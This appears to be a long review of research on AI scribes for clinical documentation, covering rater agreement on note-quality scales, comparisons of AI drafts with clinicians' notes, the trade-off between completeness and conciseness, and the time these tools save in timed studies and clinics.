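| ICC (one rater, absolute agreement) | −0.06 |
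| Gwet's AC1 | 0.90 |
| Gwet's AC2 (quadratic weights) | 0.99 |
| rWG (average over notes) | 0.98 |

These values are all calculated correctly. The two raters agree that the notes are good, but their ratings provide no evidence that they can tell which note is worse, and that ability matters more for safety.

Khan and colleagues ran into almost the same situation. Their raters gave identical scores for internal consistency to 87.3% of notes, but kappa was −0.05. The researchers attribute the low kappas to 99% of all ratings being 4 or 5, and consider percentage agreement more meaningful. That is fair for internal consistency, but not for succinctness, where the raters gave the same score to only 34.5% of notes. Choosing between 4 and 5 by coin toss would have produced matching scores about half the time. The raters' succinctness scores were always within one point, but that is nearly guaranteed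 when almost every score is a 4 or 5.

Agreement between raters using PDQI-9 varies widely. Stetson and colleagues reported an ICC of 0.83 in their original test. At the Melbourne emergency department, where pairs of raters scored about 220 notes written with and without human scribes, the correlation between the two raters' total scores was 0.07. One note got 18 points from one rater and 41 from the other. When nine raters all scored four notes chosen as good and poor examples, their scores didn't distinguish the good from the poor. The Melbourne raters had no training and spent two to four minutes on each note, so these conditions may explain the result as much as the questionnaire does. They agreed far more often, on 88% of notes, when asked whether they could manage the patient from the note if the doctor was absent.

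Palm and colleagues, by contrast, reported high agreement in 2025, with an average rWG ranging from 0.68 in cardiology to 0.88 in orthopedics. They count anything above 0.7 as high, which is an easy threshold to meet, since two raters who differed by one point on every note would reach 0.75. Both this result and the Melbourne one can be true, because rWG measures how close the scores are, while a correlation measures whether raters put the notes in the same order.

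Suki, the company behind that study, is now much more critical of PDQI-9. It reports on its website that raters could not agree on what counts as a hallucination and that even accuracy scores were unreliable. In the 2025 study, the average agreement between raters on hallucinations (rWG) had been 0.94.

A newer study of call summaries, *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer of Patients* (2026), shows why it helps to report more than one measure of agreement. Pairs of raters gave the same PDQI score 62% of the time, but the average weighted kappa was only 0.19.

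Clear definitions can help raters agree. In work by Fox and colleagues, two AI models graded the harm of 171 possible errors without written criteria, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.18. Another pair of models used the harm rubric on a larger set and reached 0.66, though the change of models and items may explain part of the improvement. An independent clinician graded 12 errors with the same rubric, matching the rubric-based grades on nine and differing by one grade on the other three.

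### A fluent draft with three dangerous errors

This AI draft of the invented diabetes visit is easy to read and mostly right:

| Part | AI draft |
|---|---|
| Subjective | Home glucose 11.2 mmol/L before breakfast yesterday. Metformin 500 mg twice daily, misses occasional evening doses. Previous quick increase caused stomach upset. Passing urine twice a night for 3 weeks. No numbness or tingling in feet. |
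| Objective | Feet examined. |
| Assessment | Type 2 diabetes, glucose above target. |
| Plan | Increase metformin to 1,000 mg twice daily. HbA1c done today. Review with result. |

The note omits the penicillin allergy and gives the dose that the doctor suggested in line 7 of the transcript but abandoned in line 9. The patient still has to book the HbA1c test.

One imaginary rater might score the draft against the transcript by skimming for matching phrases, while another might follow each decision to the end of the conversation.

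| Rating | Quick rater | Careful rater |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4 | 3 |
| Conciseness | 5 | 5 |
| Correctness | 5 | 2 |
| Average | 4.7 | 3.3 |

The quick rater notices the missing allergy but accepts "1,000 twice a day" and "HbA1c" because both appear in the transcript. The wording of some scales would even justify this. Vedadi and colleagues, for example, ask whether each statement is supported by evidence in the dialogue, and line 7 alone does support the abandoned dose.

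A strict rater using PDQI-9 could give the draft only 1 point each for accuracy and thoroughness, and it would still score 37 out of 45 if it got 5 on each of the other seven items. According to Khan and colleagues, notes that raters considered "good or excellent" in the original validation scored 36.6.

All three errors are critical under Fox and colleagues' harm rubric, which lists a missing drug allergy and a wrong dose as examples. The HbA1c entry removes a follow-up step because it shows the test as done. The patient has no reason to book it, and whoever does the review will wait for a result that never comes. But raters can only apply the rubric to errors they find, and the quick rater found one of the three.

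## Completeness and conciseness against notes written by clinicians

Experts found the interns' notes more complete when Diabetica had helped to write them, but they scored only the finished notes. To judge the AI draft itself, researchers can have a model and a clinician write up the same visit and ask blinded raters to score both versions. In one study that did this, clinicians' notes outscored those of AI scribes for all five test visits, once by 23.5 points out of 50. In another, physicians' notes scored only 0.05 points higher out of 5.

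### Eleven AI scribes and five simulated visits

The US Veterans Health Administration (VHA), the public health service for former members of the armed forces, funded the study with the larger gaps. Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Technology Used for Ambient Dictation in Primary Care*, recorded five simulated visits between clinicians and actors playing patients. Eleven AI scribes wrote a note from every recording. So did three clinicians per visit, from a group of 18 physicians, pharmacists and nurse care managers. Six blinded raters then scored the 14 notes for each visit on a ten-item version of PDQI-9, with a maximum of 50 points. Reddy and colleagues reported these averages:

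| Visit | Sound | Clinicians | AI scribes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acute low back pain | Background noise | 43.8 | 20.3 | 23.5 (p ≤ 0.001) |
| Chest pain | Patient and clinician masked | 42.2 | 34.8 | 7.4 (p ≤ 0.05) |
| Heart failure, with a nurse care manager | No special difficulty | 38.4 | 32.8 | 5.6 (p ≤ 0.05) |
| Pharmacy consultation | Patient with an accent | 39.6 | 36.3 | 3.3 (not significant) |
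| New patient with diabetes | Patient and clinician with accents | 41.8 | 38.7 | 3.1 (not significant) |

People could evidently follow the noisy recording, because the clinicians' notes scored higher for that visit than for any other. The AI drafts of the same visit averaged about 2 out of 5 per item. Clinicians' notes averaged 8.6 points more than the AI drafts over all five visits, but about 4.9 points more when the noisy visit is excluded. That visit accounts for more than half of the total gap.

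The gaps were smallest in the two visits with accents. The AI drafts may still have been worse than the clinicians' notes there, since a study with three human notes per visit could easily miss a real difference of three points. Every visit had a different medical problem, and nobody recorded a clear version of the same conversation for comparison, so the results can't establish that accents are harmless or that masks caused a seven-point gap. The heart failure visit had a larger gap than either visit with accents, although its audio wasn't especially difficult.

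Accounts differ on which visit involved masks. Melillo (2026), reporting on Reddy's talk for the American College of Physicians, describes the noisy visit as also involving masks, while EMJ's *Doctors Make Better Clinical Notes than AI Scribes* (2026) puts the masks in the chest pain visit. Jiang and colleagues added noise to recordings and changed nothing else, so their experiment is better evidence that noise by itself does damage.

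Reddy and colleagues found that, across the five visits combined, the AI drafts scored lower than the clinicians' notes on all ten items. The largest gaps were 1.23 points for thoroughness, 1.06 for organization and 1.03 for usefulness. The drafts also scored lower on succinctness, so they were both less complete and less concise. The noisy visit probably explains a good part of this, because a garbled transcript can leave out important facts and add irrelevant ones.

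Readers can't tell whether the 20.3 points came from eleven poor drafts or from a mix of decent and nearly useless ones. The study also doesn't show which AI scribe handles noise best. According to Federal Practitioner, the team's contracts prevented it from interpreting the results for individual products.

### One company's drafts of 97 real visits

Palm and colleagues used real visits that Suki's customers had recorded by October 2024. These are the items with a significant or borderline difference between the physicians' notes and the AI drafts, each scored from 1 to 5, followed by the overall average:

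| Item | Physicians' notes | AI drafts | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 3.80 | 4.22 | < 0.001 |
| Organized | 4.01 | 4.19 | 0.03 |
| Succinct | 4.40 | 3.72 | < 0.001 |
| Internally consistent | 4.47 | 4.31 | 0.004 |
| Accurate | 4.13 | 3.98 | 0.05 |
| Average of all ten items | 4.25 | 4.20 | 0.04 |

The AI drafts also scored slightly higher for usefulness, comprehensibility and fairness, but by 0.06 points or less, which could easily be chance.

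The physicians' notes scored slightly higher overall only because of succinctness. Without that item, the AI drafts would have led 4.25 to 4.23. In an editorial on the VHA study, Aaron Tierney and Kristine Lee of the Permanente Medical Group asked researchers to define in future studies how much each quality matters.

Raters preferred the AI draft in 47% of comparisons and the physician's note in 39%. Obstetrics and gynecology, where both raters favored the physician's notes, narrowed the gap considerably. In the other four specialties, raters preferred the AI draft in 83 of 160 comparisons (52%) and the physician's note in 48 (30%). Yet raters marked hallucinated content more often in the AI drafts (31%) than in the physicians' notes (20%), so their preference is a poor guide to whether a draft is safe to sign.

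### Why the results differ

Dividing the VHA totals by ten allows a rough comparison with Suki's scores, although the two studies used different items and raters. The human notes scored 4.1 points per item in the VHA study and 4.25 in Suki's, while the AI drafts scored 3.3 and 4.2. Nearly all of the difference between the studies is therefore in the scores for the AI drafts.

Sound quality explains part of the difference between the two studies. Reddy and colleagues made some of their recordings difficult on purpose, while Palm and colleagues excluded recordings too poor to transcribe, which a clinic can't do with its noisy visits. Palm and colleagues also excluded visits shorter than a minute, visits in other languages and any that could identify the patient, leaving 126 of 930. But sound quality can't explain all of the difference, because even without the noisy visit, the VHA gap was about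 0.5 points per item, ten times the Suki gap.

The choice of product probably matters too. Suki's staff tested only their own scribe, while the VHA result averages eleven. In a separate VHA simulation, *Ambient Scribe Technology in Simulated Patient Encounters Across Specialties*, two products recorded the same encounters and averaged 38.3 and 33.1 points out of 50. That gap is about as large as the one between clinicians and AI scribes in Reddy and colleagues' four less noisy visits.

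Both studies scored unedited AI drafts, so editing can't explain why their results disagree. The lack of editing also limits what we can learn from either study about signed notes. Taylor Anderson, a clinical informatics fellow at Oregon Health & Science University, told Federal Practitioner that there was no research on the edited note that would go into the chart. The trial with eight interns is a small exception, though its notes never went into a chart.

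In both studies, the clinicians who wrote the human notes had no next appointment to get to, and Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that theirs didn't write under real-world conditions. The lack of time pressure probably made the human notes better than ordinary ones, at least as records of what people said.

A hospital trial in Australia used ordinary notes instead, and the AI drafts scored higher overall. Memon, Brand and colleagues (2026), in *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, ran an AI scribe silently in five outpatient clinics and compared its drafts with the clinicians' notes for the same 18 consultations. The AI drafts averaged 37.1 out of 40 and the clinicians' notes 34.6. The drafts scored higher for thoroughness (4.56 against 3.94) and succinctness (4.61 against 4.17), but slightly lower for accuracy (4.67 against 4.83). This is weak evidence,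 because a senior clinician on the project team did all the scoring and the paper doesn't mention blinding. Still, AI drafts could plausibly compare better with notes from a busy clinic than with notes that someone had time to write carefully.

AI-drafted notes can also be judged against notes written by professional human scribes. The review *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* describes a study by Morey and colleagues that made this comparison across 710 emergency visits. Note quality was similar for adults, but the AI scribe's notes were worse for children.

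### Why it is hard to be both complete and concise

If we could list the facts in a consultation and agree on which ones matter, we could measure both qualities as fractions:

completeness = important facts in the note / important facts in the consultation

conciseness = important facts in the note / all facts in the note

Suppose a consultation contains 12 important facts. A model that includes only facts it is confident about might write eight, of which seven are important. Its draft is 58% complete and 88% concise. To capture more, the model has to include facts it is less sure about. It might then write 20, of which 11 are important, and the draft would be 92% complete but only 55% concise. (These numbers are invented.)

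The trade-off exists because the model selects the important facts imperfectly. A note containing only the 12 important facts would score 100% on both measures. A better writer can therefore improve both, and a bad transcript can make both worse. The interns' results also fit this explanation, since help from Diabetica raised completeness without a measurable loss of conciseness.

Negative findings are especially difficult. Doctors use the term "pertinent negative" for a symptom or finding whose absence matters, such as the lack of numbness in the feet of the invented diabetes patient. A model can leave out a list of these as if it were padding. One cardiologist in the VHA simulation with two products did a full review of substance use that didn't appear in the draft. "If it's not there, sometimes you assume you didn't ask," the cardiologist said.

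Ratings of conciseness can also differ by profession. In *AI Scribe in Specialized Rehabilitation*, physicians rated the AI drafts 4.7 out of 5 for succinctness, while psychologists rated them 3.7. Each group rated drafts of its own sessions, so the difference could come from the drafts or from what each profession wants in a note.

AI drafts can be shorter and less complete than human notes. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, the AI versions of 292 Dutch summaries averaged 124 words, against 204 for the physicians' versions. The AI versions had a lower median score for completeness (4.5 against 5.0) but a higher one for conciseness (5.0 against 4.5). The model wrote them from notes in the patient's chart, not from a conversation, so the study tested a different task from the scribe comparisons.

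### Extracting facts, shortening drafts and adding what is missing

Developers have tried to improve the trade-off by changing how the model writes. *FactsR* (Hansen, Krogsbøll and colleagues, 2025) describes a method from Corti, which sells it. During the consultation, one language model extracts short facts from the latest stretch of conversation. A second model checks each fact against that stretch, and a third rewrites any that fail. When the consultation ends, a model writes the note from the list of facts instead of the full transcript.

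The team tested this on PriMock57, the collection of acted British consultations, and compared it with a model that wrote notes directly from the transcripts. A language model scored completeness as the share of the clinician's note that appeared in the draft, adjusted for content that the transcript didn't support, and conciseness as the share of the draft that appeared in the clinician's note.

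| Method | Completeness | Conciseness | Supported by the transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note written from the transcript | 80.2% | 85.1% | 97.1% |
| Note written from extracted facts | 81.4% | 87.8% | 92.2% |

Completeness and conciseness both improved slightly, but Hansen and colleagues give no confidence intervals to show whether the differences exceed chance. The share of statements without support in the transcript rose from 2.9% to 7.8%. The judging model may have flagged some of these by mistake, and the clinicians' own notes had the same 7.8%. The rise is still worrying, because the developers present the method as safer. The clinicians' notes are also a questionable standard for comparison, given the gaps that Fox and colleagues found in them.

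Hansen and colleagues report much larger gains when they simulated a clinician's help. Removing an average of 6.3 facts per note raised conciseness to 94.6%, and then adding 4.1 raised completeness to 93.1%. However, the software used the clinician's note both to choose which facts to remove and add and to score the result, which the team admits is circular. The simulation gives a rough estimate of how many corrections a draft might need, but doesn't show that a real clinician would make the right ones during a consultation.

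Shortening the draft afterwards is simpler. Morse, Gilbert and colleagues did this at Included Health, a US telehealth company, and reported it in *A Custom-Built Ambient Scribe Reduces Cognitive Load and Documentation Burden* (2025). They trained a small language model on about 130,000 AI drafts paired with the versions clinicians submitted after editing. The model then shortened the history of the present illness, the note's account of the patient's current complaint.

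The model cut this part by 17%, from an average of 1,215 characters to 1,005, and made it less repetitive, but it also removed some pertinent negatives. The clinicians' own edits, which the model was supposed to imitate, had shortened the same part by only about 4%. The model's output was also less similar to the submitted notes than the original drafts were. Included Health doesn't keep transcripts, so the model could not check whether a sentence it removed recorded something important. Morse and colleagues have not yet tested whether clinicians prefer the shorter notes.

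The opposite approach is to look for missing facts and add them. In *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation*, Hossain, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had a language model list the medical concepts in a transcript. Software then compared this list with the finished draft, and a model added a sentence for each missing concept that the transcript supported. They tested the method on recordings of rehabilitation sessions, using the therapists' notes as the reference.

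The method increased completeness with every model tested. With GPT-5 Pro, for example, the share of the therapist's statements that appeared in the draft rose from 43.4% to 46.6%. The method recovered about one more of the therapist's statements per note, but the three models in a closer analysis added between 22 and 50 statements per note to do so. Averaged over four models, the share of the draft's statements that matched the therapist's note fell from 26.3% to 22.0%.

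A judging model found support in the transcript for 75% of the additions, so most of the extra text was true. Some of it may have been worth recording even though the therapist left it out. But someone still has to read it, and the remaining quarter consists of fabrications, errors by the judging model, or a mix of both.

Of these methods, only fact extraction improved both completeness and conciseness, and its gains were small. Stronger models may improve on these results by identifying important facts more accurately, but they still can't extract facts that the recording doesn't contain.

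### What nobody says aloud

Hossain and colleagues measured how much of the content in therapists' notes was missing from the session recordings. They used 45 sessions of physical, occupational and speech therapy with hospital inpatients. The average transcript had 2,189 words, and the average therapist's note had 163. The researchers broke the notes into 862 claims and had five language models vote on whether the transcript supported each one.

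A majority found support for 387 of the 862 claims (45%). The other 475 came from elsewhere, such as watching the patient walk, measuring a distance, reading the chart or making a clinical judgment. A therapist can see how steadily someone moves from bed to chair without describing it aloud, as with the foot examination in the invented diabetes visit.

The 45% is a rough figure because the five models were divided on 481 of the claims. They all agreed that the transcript supported another 156 and didn't support the remaining 225. The general pattern is still clear, since drafts by Qwen3-235B, a large open model, contained 64% of the claims with majority support in the transcript and only 17% of the rest. Some of that 17% may be correct guesses, and some may be claims the judging models misclassified. Adding missing concepts raised the two figures to 69% and 18%, so the method helped mainly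 with claims that the transcript supported.

Rehabilitation is an extreme case because so much of the work is physical. When Hossain and colleagues tested their models on the simulated outpatient visits in ACI-Bench, the first drafts contained 77% to 83% of the claims in the reference notes, compared with 17% to 43% for the rehabilitation sessions. A high completeness score on acted conversations is therefore weak evidence of how complete drafts will be in a clinic where the important findings are visual.

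It also matters for the comparisons by Reddy and colleagues and by Palm and colleagues. The clinicians in those studies wrote from recordings, so they, like the AI scribes, had no access to findings that nobody said aloud. A clinician who had examined the patient would have known more, so neither study could detect this weakness of AI drafts, however good its raters were.

One clinician in the Australian trial said, "I don't necessarily say everything." Another explained that doctors give patients only the general meaning of a scan, while the patient's GP wants the precise terms. Memon and colleagues found that drafts and final notes shared less wording in specialties that rely on a long patient history, such as endocrinology. Doctors in these specialties were adding earlier diagnoses and results from the chart.

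A connection to the patient's record could supply the scan report and the old results, but not today's foot examination. Hossain and colleagues suggest using video or sensors to capture findings that can only be seen. Clinicians can also say their findings aloud, but a gastroenterologist in the VHA simulation with two products disliked having to talk to patients that way, saying, "I'm becoming more robotic than a human."

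## Time to produce a note in timed tasks

The eight interns finished their notes 23% faster with Diabetica's help. In other timed experiments, the effect of AI help ranged from cutting the time by more than half to increasing it by almost a third. The experiments differed both in their tasks and in which parts of the work researchers timed.

### When to start and stop the clock

A fair comparison times everything a clinician does to produce the note. Without AI, the clinician recalls or looks up the facts, writes them down and rereads the result. With AI, the clinician waits for the draft, then reads, checks, corrects and saves it. Researchers can leave out the consultation, which happens either way, unless clinicians type during it.

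Murray, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, show how much the choice matters. Nine primary care doctors in Toronto each saw four simulated patients, two with an AI scribe and two without, while cameras recorded what they did. These are the average times:

| What the clock covers | Without AI scribe | With AI scribe |
|---|---|---|
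| Typing and handwriting | 329 seconds | 100 seconds |
| End of conversation to saved note | 155 seconds | 209 seconds |
| Whole encounter | 923 seconds | 861 seconds |

The team's main result, a 69% reduction in documentation time, comes from the first row, which excludes time spent silently reading a draft. When reading time is included, the doctors took 54 seconds longer with the AI scribe, and probably about half of that was spent waiting for the draft (29 seconds on average). Neither this difference nor the one for the whole encounter was statistically significant.

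The doctors typed for 194 seconds during the visit without the AI scribe and not at all with it, but visits with the scribe were only about a minute shorter. They may have spent the rest of the time they would have been typing on the patient. Similarly, observers in real clinics in *Ambient scribe in general practice* found that documentation took 42.7 seconds less per consultation but consultations were no shorter.

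The order of the tasks can also distort the result, because people get faster with practice. All nine Toronto doctors saw the patients in the same order and used the AI scribe only for the second and fourth. Each patient therefore seems to have been seen either always with the scribe or always without it, so some of the difference in time could come from the patients or from the doctors' practice.

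### Notes from conversations

*A preliminary study on evaluating Consultation Notes with Post-Editing* (Moramarco, Savkov and colleagues, 2021) reports an early test at Babylon Health, a British healthcare company. Three doctors listened to three mock consultations and wrote part of the note for each. They then edited drafts of the same part by two language models, much weaker than today's. They also edited the original note by the doctor who had held the consultation, but the team told them a machine had written it.

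Editing time varied greatly with the doctors' habits. Doctor A, who fixed only substantial problems, averaged 211 seconds to write a note and 83 seconds to edit an AI draft. Doctor B, who edited extensively, averaged 234 seconds to write a note and 217 seconds to edit an AI draft. Doctor B also averaged 175 seconds to edit the human-written notes, so machine errors can't be the only reason for the slow editing. The third doctor was so frustrated with one draft that they pasted in their own note instead. All three wrote their own note before editing the others, so they already knew the facts, which may have sped up the editing.

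Van Buchem, Kant and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a Digital Scribe System on Clinical Documentation Time and Quality*, timed 21 medical students at Leiden University Medical Center in the Netherlands. The students had a bachelor's degree in medicine and had taken a course in clinical documentation. They listened to recordings of mock consultations, most of them about chest pain. Each student wrote four summaries without AI, then edited eight drafts from the Dutch AI scribe Autoscriber, then wrote four more without AI. Timing started after the recording had ended and, for the AI-assisted summaries, the draft had appeared, so the results exclude the wait for the draft. Three students complained that the tool sometimes took very long or got stuck.

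The abstract gives a median of 202 seconds for writing summaries without AI and 186 seconds for editing a draft, a saving of 8%, which Kerimoğlu and colleagues repeat in their review. But the results table gives 152 seconds for editing, and the results text gives 186 seconds as the median for all summaries, with and without AI combined. The abstract therefore seems to contain a mistake, and the real saving was probably 50 seconds, or 25%.

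The students also got faster with practice. Their median time without AI fell from 246 seconds in the first batch to 188 in the last. The comparison is fair if they improved steadily, because the early and late batches then balance out. But if they did most of their learning in the first four summaries, it is fairer to compare 188 seconds with 152, a saving of 36 seconds, or 19%.

The summaries that took less time had lower median quality scores. Other students, who didn't know how each summary had been made, rated them on a shortened PDQI-9 with a maximum of 35 points. The median was 31 for summaries written without AI, 29 for edited drafts and 25 for unedited ones. For 5 of 18 students, editing a draft took longer than writing without AI, although those differences could be due to chance. Three of the paper's authors work for the company behind Autoscriber.

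*Comparison of medical history documentation efficiency and quality based on GPT-4o* (Lu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports a far larger gap. Five hematology residents took an average of 14.9 minutes to write up a patient's history from a transcript, while GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, took 40 seconds. Two senior physicians scored the records for 65 cases and gave the residents an average of 89.6 out of 100 and GPT-4o 88.9. The team had decided in advance to treat a difference of less than five points as unimportant.

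However, the 40 seconds exclude a lot of work that people did to prepare the transcripts. Language experts corrected the speech recognition errors, and senior physicians confirmed the medical content. A linguist and an IT specialist then removed filler words, standardized the medical terms, put the questions and answers in order and added labels such as "symptom description". Lu and colleagues acknowledge that a full comparison should count the time for processing the dialogue and correcting the transcript. The residents worked from the same prepared text, so the preparation gave neither side an advantage, but a clinic would have to do this work or automate it.

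Nobody edited GPT-4o's records either, so the study compares the time to write a finished record with the time to generate a draft. A resident who spent ten minutes reviewing each draft would still finish about four minutes sooner than one who wrote the record alone. The residents' times had a standard deviation of only 28 seconds, which is surprisingly little for five people writing up 65 cases.

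### Notes from charts and other data

The next three studies gave the model a patient's records instead of a consultation. Here a draft can save the clinician time searching the chart as well as time writing.

Song, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, found that drafts cut the median writing time for discharge notes from 69.5 to 32.0 seconds at a hospital in Seoul. Six emergency physicians wrote notes for 50 past cases, then repeated the same cases an hour later with drafts already loaded. A small language model that the team had trained on the hospital's own cases wrote the drafts from the first emergency record and either the request for a specialist's opinion or the list of prescriptions.

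The order of the tasks favored the drafts, because each physician had written up every case an hour earlier. Ordinary practice probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The Leiden students became 24% faster between their two batches without AI, and the same improvement would reduce 69.5 seconds to about 53, still well above 32. But the students had new cases each time, and remembering the same patient could save much more time. The drafts were also preloaded, so the physicians didn't have to wait for them.

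Three other emergency physicians rated the notes from 1 to 5 without knowing how each one had been written:

| Average rating | Written without AI | Unedited draft | Edited draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.03 | 4.34 | 4.23 |
| Correctness | 4.20 | 4.45 | 4.38 |
| Conciseness | 4.11 | 3.98 | 4.23 |

Editing made the drafts more concise but slightly less complete and slightly less correct. These losses may not be real, because the raters saw each unedited draft six times, once alongside each physician's notes, and may have come to recognize it. When Song and colleagues used only the first rating of each case, edited and unedited drafts differed significantly only in conciseness.

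The team also checked the 50 drafts for errors and found six with omissions and one with a fabrication, a splint and dressing that the patient never received. Five of the six physicians removed the fabrication, but the least experienced left it in. So physicians working at this speed can catch an invented procedure, but one example is too few to estimate how often they would.

The randomized trial in Kyoto, *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, avoids the problem of repeated cases because each doctor worked either with drafts or without them. Seventeen of the 21 doctors completed the trial. They wrote a discharge summary and then a discharge referral for each of six simulated eye patients. For doctors who worked with drafts, the model drafted both documents from the patient's records.

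| Document | Time without drafts | Difference with drafts | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge summary | About 446 seconds | 59.4 seconds less | 150.6 less to 31.7 more |
| Discharge referral | About 170 seconds | 52.9 seconds more | 7.0 less to 112.9 more |

These estimates correspond to 13% less time for summaries and 31% more for referrals, although both intervals are consistent with no difference. A doctor who wrote both documents would save only about six seconds per patient.

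The Kyoto team suggests that doctors vary more in how they write referrals, so a draft from a rigid template needs more rewriting. Unedited referrals were also rated lower than unedited summaries (an average of 5.3 versus 6.0 out of 10), which fits this explanation. The fixed order, with the summary before the referral, may also have contributed, because doctors who had just written the summary themselves had already found most of the facts for the referral, while doctors with drafts had a second machine-written text to check.

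The extra time may have improved quality. Edited referrals averaged 8.0, compared with 6.8 for those written without AI. The raters did not know which group a document came from, but only one expert rated each case, so the scores depend heavily on individual taste.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence*, found that physicians perceived no time saving from AI drafts. Three physicians reviewed 24 reports on how well patients with chronic diseases were following their treatment. A small language model had drafted the reports from medication lists, device readings and a short dialogue. The physicians rated the drafts about as good as their own reports and changed an estimated 8.3% of the content. But they rated the time saved at 4.79 on a ten-point scale, where 5 meant it took the same time as writing the report themselves.

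Zhang and colleagues call this an "accountability paradox". They argue that physicians are responsible for the report and must therefore check all of it, however accurate the draft is. This is plausible, but the study can't confirm it. The physicians rated the time instead of measuring it, and they compared it with their usual practice, in which a report takes at least 15 minutes. The result also depends heavily on one physician, whose average rating was 4.00. The other two together averaged 5.19, which indicates a slight time saving.

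### When a draft saves time

A simple formula shows when a draft is worth having:

saving = *W* − (*G* + *R* + *V* + *C*)

An AI draft saves the doctor time only if waiting for it, reading it, verifying its facts and correcting it take less time in total than writing the note without AI. The wait counts as zero if the doctor can do something useful during it.

The illustrative figures below assume that a doctor reads five words per second, takes six seconds to verify a fact and 15 seconds to correct an error, and waits 15 seconds for any draft. The reading speed is set slightly below six words per second because looking for errors takes more care. Six was the average that participants reported in *An Exploration of Post-Editing Effectiveness in Text Summarization* (Lai, Smith-Renner and colleagues, 2022), a study of news and social media summaries.

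| Draft | *W* | *G* | *R* | *V* | *C* | Saving (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 words, 5 of 20 facts verified, 3 errors | 200 | 15 | 30 | 30 | 45 | 80 |
| The same, but all 20 facts verified | 200 | 15 | 30 | 120 | 45 | −10 |
| The same as the first, but 8 errors | 200 | 15 | 30 | 30 | 120 | 5 |
| 40 words, 2 facts verified, 1 error | 50 | 15 | 8 | 12 | 15 | 0 |

In the first example, the doctor could verify 18 facts before the saving disappeared.

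The time it takes to write a note grows roughly in proportion to its length, but so does the time it takes to read, verify and correct a draft. Length therefore matters mainly because of fixed delays, such as the wait for the draft, which can cancel the whole saving on a very short note. Length can't explain all the results above. Physicians in Seoul halved the time for notes that otherwise took just over a minute, while those in Kyoto took longer over referrals that otherwise took almost three. When a draft is longer than the note the clinician would have written, the extra text adds reading time without saving any writing. Vedadi and colleagues point out that g-AMIE's wordy notes took longer to read and edit.

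Clinicians can check general information against what they already know. In *Large language models versus expert clinicians in optimizing Chinese patient education materials*, a clinician took 18.5 minutes to write a text about jaw disorders and 5.1 minutes to review a draft of one. Such a text contains no individual patient's doses or allergies to verify.

Checking a draft line by line against its source is much slower. *CARE* (2026) presents a tool for finding omissions in medical summaries. In a small test, three clinicians read source documents, marked important facts missing from the summaries and edited the summaries, which took about eight seconds per source sentence. At that pace, a consultation of 150 sentences would take 20 minutes to check, longer than even the hematology residents needed to write a full history. An AI draft of a routine note can save time only if the doctor checks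 it mostly from memory and looks up a few facts.

**Familiarity with the case.** A doctor who has just seen the patient can verify much of the draft from memory. Moramarco and colleagues therefore expected editing to work better for consultation notes than for other summaries, whose editors would usually have to read the source first. But familiarity also makes writing faster, so writing time (*W*) and verification time (*V*) both fall. Lai and colleagues found that editing a draft was most useful to people who knew little about the subject.

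**Quality of the draft.** Correcting a draft can take as long as writing from scratch. In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine eye specialists answered patients' questions about cataract surgery. Their answers were short messages, not clinical notes, but the team recorded which drafts the doctors changed. An answer took 52.0 seconds to write without AI and 27.9 seconds with an editable AI draft. The doctors changed only 34 of the 144 drafts, and those took 50.2 seconds each. The other 110 must have taken about 21 seconds on average, so nearly all of the time saved came from drafts the doctors accepted unchanged.

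Revising an answer took even longer, 85.3 seconds, when the doctors had to type instructions for the model instead of editing the text directly.

Doctors accepted some drafts that differed from what they would have written. One draft included advice that patients could wash their hair in the shower a week after surgery. The doctor who reviewed it would have said two weeks but left it unchanged because it was "not completely wrong".

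## Time saved in clinics and time spent reading longer notes

AI scribes save time in real clinics, but usually less than in the best results from timed tasks. In a randomized trial in Los Angeles, one of two AI scribes cut the time doctors spent on each note by 9.5%, while the other made no clear difference. Other people in the clinic who must read the finished note also lose time if the scribe makes it longer.

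### Measuring time in a working clinic

Most studies measure time with logs from the electronic record system, which register when someone opens a note, works on it and closes it. Researchers can therefore follow thousands of clinicians without interrupting them. But the logs omit work done elsewhere, such as reading a draft in the AI scribe's phone app. Depending on how the software treats idle time, they may also omit time a doctor spends reading without touching the mouse, or include time when a doctor leaves a note open during a phone call.

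Logs can also show time saved when the working day is no shorter. A doctor who stops typing during the visit may spend that time on the patient instead, as seems to have happened in the Toronto simulation.

Researchers often convert log data to a standard eight-hour day so that they can compare part-time and full-time clinicians. A few days with very little scheduled patient time can distort the resulting average. For example, a doctor who has one scheduled hour of patients and then spends 30 minutes on notes in the evening would count as doing four hours of evening work per day.

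Observers can time the whole visit, including work the log doesn't record. They are expensive, so these studies are small, and a doctor may work differently with an observer in the room.

Asking clinicians how much time they save is cheaper than measuring it, but less reliable. *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes* (Sanmark, Vartiainen and colleagues, 2026) uses software data on how 1,295 European clinicians edited their drafts, but the time saving it reports comes from a survey of 177 clinicians. Some of the team work for Tandem Health, which makes the scribe. In *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology to Assist With Documentation Burden* (2025), one doctor estimated a saving of 15 minutes a day and another about two hours a week, while a third found the tool "far less time-saving than I had anticipated". All three may be right, but few doctors know exactly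 how long their notes took before they used the tool.

Another problem is that clinicians often choose whether to use the scribe. For *Evaluation of an Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation Platform for Clinicians* (2025), the Californian health system Sutter Health picked 100 clinicians, including clinical leaders and medical software enthusiasts. In *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* (2026), doctors at Stanford's emergency department decided for each patient whether to use the scribe. The review *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* summarizes what is probably the same study. Doctors spent 28% less time on documentation during the shift when they used the scribe, but they used it mostly for less urgent patients who didn't need an interpreter. Notes on these patients may be quicker to write anyway. The top 10% of users also accounted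 for 70.5% of the visits with the scribe, so the result depends heavily on a few doctors' habits.

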